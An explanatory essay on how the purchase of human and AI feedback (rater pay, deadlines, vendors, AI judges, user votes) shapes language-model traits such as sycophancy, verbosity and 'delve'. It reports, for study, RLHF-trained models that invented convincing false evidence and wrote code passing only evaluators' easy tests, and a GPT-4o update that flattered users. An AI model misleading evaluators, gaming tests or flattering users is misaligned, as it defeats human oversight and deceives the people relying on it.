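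The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train on, so they watched how people checked code. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the humans agreed with one another.

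The evaluators were 35 freelancers from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. On the reading task they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues had dropped ten of the original 45 Upwork recruits and ten of the original 20 students, mostly for carelessness, cheating or blind agreement with the model.

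RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. It changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal:

| | Reading, reward from similar judgments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

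In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

When it defended a wrong answer, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

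Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the true answers instead of an imitation of human judgment. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people much less often. This comparison is the best part of the design because it shows that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The increase in errors is worse than the average rates suggest. Before RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer 46.7% of the time. If three evaluators judged independently, a majority would accept it 45% of the time, so voting helped only slightly. After RLHF, one evaluator accepted a wrong answer 70.2% of the time, and a majority of three independent evaluators would accept it 79% of the time. Training had turned scattered mistakes into shared ones, which adding more raters can't fix. A lab that used these verdicts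 to train its next model would be training it on labels that favoured persuasive errors.

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so people with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so they can't say how many errors a longer one would have prevented. The labels used to train the models were collected with no such limit. The judgments behind the first reward came from people told to do their best, and the Arena votes came from website visitors who could take as long as they liked. The experiment shows that a model trained on ordinary human approval can mislead people who are short of time, but it doesn't show whether a vendor's deadlines make the model more misleading.

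The programming result is more relevant to that second question. Its reward simulated a checker who runs only two easy tests, and the model learned to satisfy that checker. A vendor that sells an RL environment with a similarly simple grader provides much the same reward.

Commercial raters could do better or worse than Wen's evaluators. Many can search the web, some spend hours on a task, and they often compare two answers, which makes some mistakes easier to see. But few earn double for being right, and their vendor may never have screened out the careless half. The 2026 work tests other steps in the process. Shapira and colleagues used no human evaluators, and Wu did not compare hurried people with unhurried ones. To settle the question, a lab would have to train one model on labels from rushed raters and another on labels from the same kind of raters who have ample time.

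### Replacing the paid rater with an AI judge

The error rate of AI feedback isn't obviously lower than that of human feedback, even though AI feedback should remove most of the errors that come from pay and deadlines. An AI judge doesn't skim to beat a timer or become less consistent over the day. Gao and colleagues collected estimates for several datasets. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, human labels differed from the reference 19–37% of the time and AI labels 15–34%.

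Labels with similar error rates can contain very different errors. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased AI teacher by giving each answer 20 numerical features and adding a second set of weights, the bias, to the true weights. If the bias is as strong as the true weights and unrelated to them, the teacher gets a quarter of pairs wrong. It gives the same verdict on a pair every time, so buying more labels would not help, whereas it would if 25% of labels were flipped at random.

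A single software bug can also spoil an AI-labelled dataset. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI ratings, had a scoring bug that people found only by reading through the data months after release. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

Wu tested how stable 15 AI models' preferences were. Each model chose between two answers and was then calmly told that it had picked the other one. Nine almost always detected the error, while the other six accepted the false account between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the typical model switched on 91% of trials. These results suggest that many of the judgments are shallow, but they don't give an error rate for AI feedback, because nobody argues with an AI judge in ordinary labelling.

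People did worse on a version of the first test. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. They couldn't see both answers at that point, so poor memory may explain some of these results. Even so, the findings are a problem for vendors and labs that ask for a written justification as proof of careful reading.

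### Mixed curation and users' choices

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. People checked a small set under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models on other points but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and retrieved up to eight new pairs similar to each one it got wrong. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team ran this cycle eight times. In the second stage, the reward models and AI judges sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

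The team's reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion, averaged 73.8. Even a version with 1.7 billion scored 75.2. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distorts a reward model's judgments, the 8-billion model scored 82.6, up from 64.7 for the team's previous model of that size. The starting models and the amount of data also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to curation, though Liu and colleagues report that removing the human checks or the examples made the results worse.

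This method targets random mistakes by having the AI judges vote and using the reward model to flag labels that look out of place. It could also preserve a bias, because in the second stage the team did no further checks on pairs whose labels the reward model confidently agreed with, and kept them all. If that model favoured bullet points, pairs in which the bulleted answer won would skip further checks. The RM-Bench score suggests this did not happen on a large scale with the styles RM-Bench covers.

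Two labs that compared their reward models could also easily mistake agreement caused by a shared base model or similar training data for independent confirmation. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, an older benchmark, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data.

Labs can also collect preferences from users instead of hired raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows people two answers and asks them to choose. Users know what they wanted from their own question and have no quota to meet, but nobody checks whether they read both answers. Cai and Li tested their attentiveness filter on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by one to six points. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no evidence of attentiveness to use and made no difference.

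Cai and Li simulated careless users who choose at random, so the gains they report apply only to random error. Shapira and colleagues suspect that users' choices have a worse problem. People who share a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it, and the person most likely to share a belief in a prompt is the one who wrote it. They therefore conjecture that labels from users produce more sycophantic models than labels from outsiders. Chatbot Arena's visitors showed a large preference for undeserved agreement, which fits this conjecture, but they also differed from paid raters in other ways.

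### What people are still paid to judge

Cheap AI labels have replaced human labels for much of the routine work. In the Skywork project, people set the standard, checked facts and labelled a small reference set, while AI models labelled nearly all the data. A lab that works this way buys fewer human judgments and needs them most where its models fail or disagree.

Market incentives may also favour careful human work. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that labs would soon spend a few thousand dollars on each RL task and turn from low-paid contractors to full-time specialists. They based this on an estimate by their company, Mechanize, that each task uses $2,400 of computing. The estimate assumes five training runs of 64 attempts each, at 500,000 tokens an attempt and $15 per million tokens. Most prices that Barber and Denain heard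 were below that forecast, but the argument that computing costs make careful human work worth buying is sound.

This shift can reduce bias but also make it more harmful. Specialists with more time per item have less reason to take shortcuts. But the remaining human judgments are on close and difficult cases, where agreement with an expert is the poorest measure of a rater's care and where Wu found that consistently wrong labels do the most damage. Each judgment also affects more labels. In a pipeline like Skywork's, if a rater mistakes a confident answer for a correct one, AI judges may follow that example when labelling many similar pairs.

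## Deployed models: can a trait be traced to how feedback was bought?

Nobody outside a lab can rerun its training with different raters, so outsiders have to work backwards from a released model's text to try to link its traits to the feedback used to train it. Most traits have several possible causes. People have tried this with the frequent use of words like "delve", flattery, and long, heavily formatted answers.

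### "Delve" and the raters' English

In April 2024, the software developer Willison (2024) noted on his blog that "delve" was appearing 10 to 100 times more often in articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, than a few years earlier. The journalist Alex Hern had just proposed a cause in a Guardian column, quoted in Elezea's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024). Turning a language model into a chatbot takes hundreds of thousands of hours of feedback, so AI companies hire English speakers in poorer countries, where wages are lower. Hern suggested that "delve" is more common in the English these raters speak, for example in Nigeria.

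If Hern is right, labs changed their models' vocabulary by choosing raters based on price. The idea is most plausible for raters who write example answers, because they supply their own words. Raters who choose between two answers can only reinforce words that the model already uses.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 50 words that had spread through PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more than human authors had. They then looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which samples the English of many countries, and found no sign that they were especially common in any country's English.

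The national samples are small, mostly about a million words each. If a word appears three times per million words in Britain and six times in Nigeria, two samples of that size would show no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction, about 20% of the time. Testing the 21 words together is stronger, so the result is evidence against a general link with any one dialect, but the comparison could easily miss a difference in "delve" alone.

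Juzek and Ward discuss several other explanations, and more than one could be true:

| Possible cause | How it would work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' dialect | Raters write or prefer words that are common where they live | No support in the corpus, but the samples are small |
| Raters' age | Young raters like words that are already spreading | Almost all 21 words were becoming more common before ChatGPT |
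| Haste | Raters who skim take certain words as a sign of quality | Nobody has tested it |
| Original training text | The model uses the words as often as its sources did | The words are much rarer in Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts |
| Example answers | The model imitates answers that contain the words | Labs rarely publish these answers |
| Scientific style | The model associates the words with academic writing | Doesn't explain where the association came from |

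Dialect and haste would both implicate the way labs buy feedback. Age might too, if the work mostly attracts young people.

### Do raters prefer these words?

A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 suggests that the preference for such words develops late in training. Juzek and Ward measured how hard it was for each version to predict the next word of an abstract. For the base version, which had only learned to continue text, ChatGPT's abstracts were very slightly harder to predict than human ones (1.633 against 1.616). For the chat version, they were much easier (0.886 against 1.051). But the chat version had been through both RLHF and training on example answers, so either could be responsible.

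In a follow-up, Juzek and Ward (2025, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and instruction-trained versions of a newer Llama model and asked each to continue. The instruction-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The exact ratio for "nuanced" is unreliable because the base version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words.

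Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They used Llama to write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version containing many of the favoured words with one of similar length containing few. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and paid them an average of $15 an hour. After excluding almost half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

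This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main significance test treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its z of 33.2 comes from comparing the 52.4% with zero. Compared with 50%, z is about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

The preference also seems too small to explain the biggest changes in vocabulary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 52.4% of comparisons gives a reward advantage of about 0.10. Even with β at 10, the hardest training in the earlier sycophancy example, that would multiply the odds of a favoured version by only 2.6. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Participants tended to reject the versions containing "nuanced", choosing them only 46.6% of the time. Perhaps they recognised it as a chatbot's word,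 as Juzek and Ward suspect. If they didn't, something besides raters' preferences must have made it so common.

This experiment didn't include "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing a well-known AI word. In their 2024 trial, 201 people in India had rejected abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence about 58% of the time. That trial was inconclusive, partly because ChatGPT had to put the chosen words into each abstract whether or not they fitted.

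Neither experiment tests the effect of how labs buy feedback. The 2025 participants all came from poorer countries, with no British or American group for comparison, and nobody varied their pay or deadlines. Juzek and Ward discarded ratings that took less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time, or roughly 15 seconds for a pair of abstracts. This was sensible quality control, but it removed the hurried ratings that could have shown whether haste matters. They acknowledge that researchers can't ethically reproduce the worst working conditions in the industry.

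### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

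OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

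Changing the signals' weights can have this effect even if every rating stays the same. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer's score, while the user signal adds 0.8. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, flattery lowers the score by 0.37 points (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.8). If its weight falls to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.02 points, so training starts to encourage it.

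The people pressing the feedback buttons had no hourly rate, quota or reviewer, so a model can become more sycophantic without a vendor's involvement. OpenAI doesn't say where its primary signal came from. If that signal came from paid raters, bought feedback was limiting the sycophancy.

User approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to release it. A small number of users tried the new version before the launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

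OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To find out which mattered, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without each change in turn, then without various combinations of them. It has not published such a test, and it called its explanation an "early assessment".

The account also explains only why GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, and labels from vendors could have contributed to any sycophancy it already had. Paid crowdworkers and unpaid visitors to Chatbot Arena both tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, so neither group stands out as the likely source.

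### Why long answers are hard to explain

Long, confident and heavily formatted answers are even harder to trace, because nearly everyone involved has some reason to favour them. Hurried raters can judge length and layout at a glance. Users may like an answer that looks thorough. Labs ask raters to reward completeness, as NVIDIA did. A lab that wants to rank high on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena has to please its voters, who favour length and structure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues observe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that investors, the media and the public rely on published test results to choose between models, even though leaderboards are often flawed.

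Test scoring is another possible cause of confident answers. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. A lab that trains for such tests could get an overconfident model without using human raters.

A weak influence from any of these groups might be enough to produce the habit. Juzek and Ward cite work by Zhang and colleagues showing that slight differences in the preference for features such as bold type and emoji can substantially change a model's behaviour. The strength of a habit is therefore a poor guide to the strength of its cause.

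If hurried raters and users' tastes would each make long answers 90% likely, seeing long answers gives no reason to blame one rather than the other. Researchers would need to look for patterns that the explanations don't share:

| Main cause | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Hurried paid raters | Answers get shorter when the lab gives raters more time, especially on subjects that take long to check |
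| Users' tastes | Answers get longer when the lab adds user ratings, even if its vendors' labels stay the same |
| Public leaderboards | Answers get shorter when a leaderboard starts correcting for length |
| The lab's instructions | Answers change when the instructions do, whichever vendor supplies the labels |
| Training beyond the labelled range | Answers become longer than any that raters compared |

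Outsiders can check the leaderboard prediction if they know when the scoring rules changed. Checking the other predictions requires records that only the lab or its vendors have.

### What a convincing test would need

To trace a trait to how feedback was bought, a lab would need to know which vendor supplied each label, what the rater earned and how much time the rater had. It could then assemble sets of labels that differ in only one of these respects, train the same starting model on each set and compare the results. NVIDIA came fairly close to this when it trained reward models on two vendors' labels, but the vendors had worked on different prompts.

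Most labs' existing records would have the same problem. If a lab sends hard medical questions to an expensive vendor and small talk to a cheap one, the model trained on the expensive labels may write longer answers simply because medical questions need them. The lab could match the prompts by subject and difficulty, but sending the same pairs of answers to both vendors would be safer.

A lab could test whether dialect or haste explains a model's overuse of "delve" by collecting four sets of labels, from Nigerian and American raters with and without a tight deadline, and training a model on each. Both models trained on Nigerian labels should overuse the word if dialect is the cause, and both trained on hurried labels should if haste is. It's also possible that only the model trained on hurried Nigerian labels would overuse it, perhaps because those raters fall back on familiar signs of good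 writing when rushed. A lab that changed one condition at a time could miss that.

The lab would have to repeat the training, because a model can turn out differently each time even with the same data. Suppose the average length of its answers varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 10 words. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-word difference between two sets of labels, the lab would need about 16 training runs on each set. This would be far too expensive for a flagship model but affordable for a small one, though the labels may not affect a small model in the same way.

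Several labs left Scale AI for other vendors in June 2025, but it would be hard for outsiders to trace changes in the labs' later models to the switch. If Scale's labels had encouraged some habit, it might have faded in those models, but the labs were also changing their training methods throughout this period. Outsiders also don't know which models learned from Scale's labels, how long the labs went on using the old data, or how many of the same raters they ended up hiring through other vendors.

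### What labs disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on how much they publish about their models. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers the flagship models of 13 companies as of May 2025. Three of its 100 questions directly concern bought feedback. They cover where new human-generated data came from, what instructions its creators received, and how those people were paid, where they were located and what protections they had.

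OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on all three. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists each as "Not disclosed" for OpenAI's o3 model. In the model's system card, a document labs publish to describe a model and its safety tests, OpenAI says only that some of the data came from users or from "human trainers and researchers".

Anthropic discloses a little more. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company uses its own teams and various outside vendors, but treats further details as proprietary. Its system card for Claude 4 lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors". Anthropic publishes wellbeing standards for vendors and says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but doesn't disclose what they pay. It had published instructions from its early RLHF research, but the index gave it no credit for these because nobody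 outside the company knows whether they are still in use.

Wan and colleagues also score each company on the 12 questions about how it acquired its data. The average was 31%. OpenAI scored 8%, Anthropic 25%, Google and Meta 33%, and xAI and Mistral 0%. IBM scored 100%, so a company can answer all these questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask how a model was made before they rely on it. Labs with popular chatbots face less of that pressure.

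The average score for all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. That exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the questions were new and several others had become stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, which is a clearer sign of reluctance.

A company could earn full marks on the index without disclosing enough to trace a trait to a contract. The question about workers covers their pay, main countries and protections, and a company can earn the point by stating that it doesn't know. The index does not cover time limits or quality checks for raters, or which labels trained which version of a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due to start in August 2026, and Wan and colleagues expect this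 to make companies somewhat more open. But a summary of sources would not connect individual labels to pay and deadlines either.

Labs have commercial reasons for this secrecy, since a competitor could learn from their instructions and choice of vendors. Juzek and Ward suspect that labs also want to avoid scrutiny of working conditions. Outsiders can only compare finished models, or versions of open models that differ by several kinds of training at once. When something goes publicly wrong, the lab may explain it, as happened with GPT-4o, but outsiders can't check the explanation.

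A lab could publish useful evidence without revealing much. It could call its vendors A, B and C, sort raters' pay and time limits into broad bands, and show how often each group, given the same pairs of answers, chose the longer, more confident or more flattering one. If it also trained small models on each group's labels, outsiders could see whether any difference between the groups carried over to the models.
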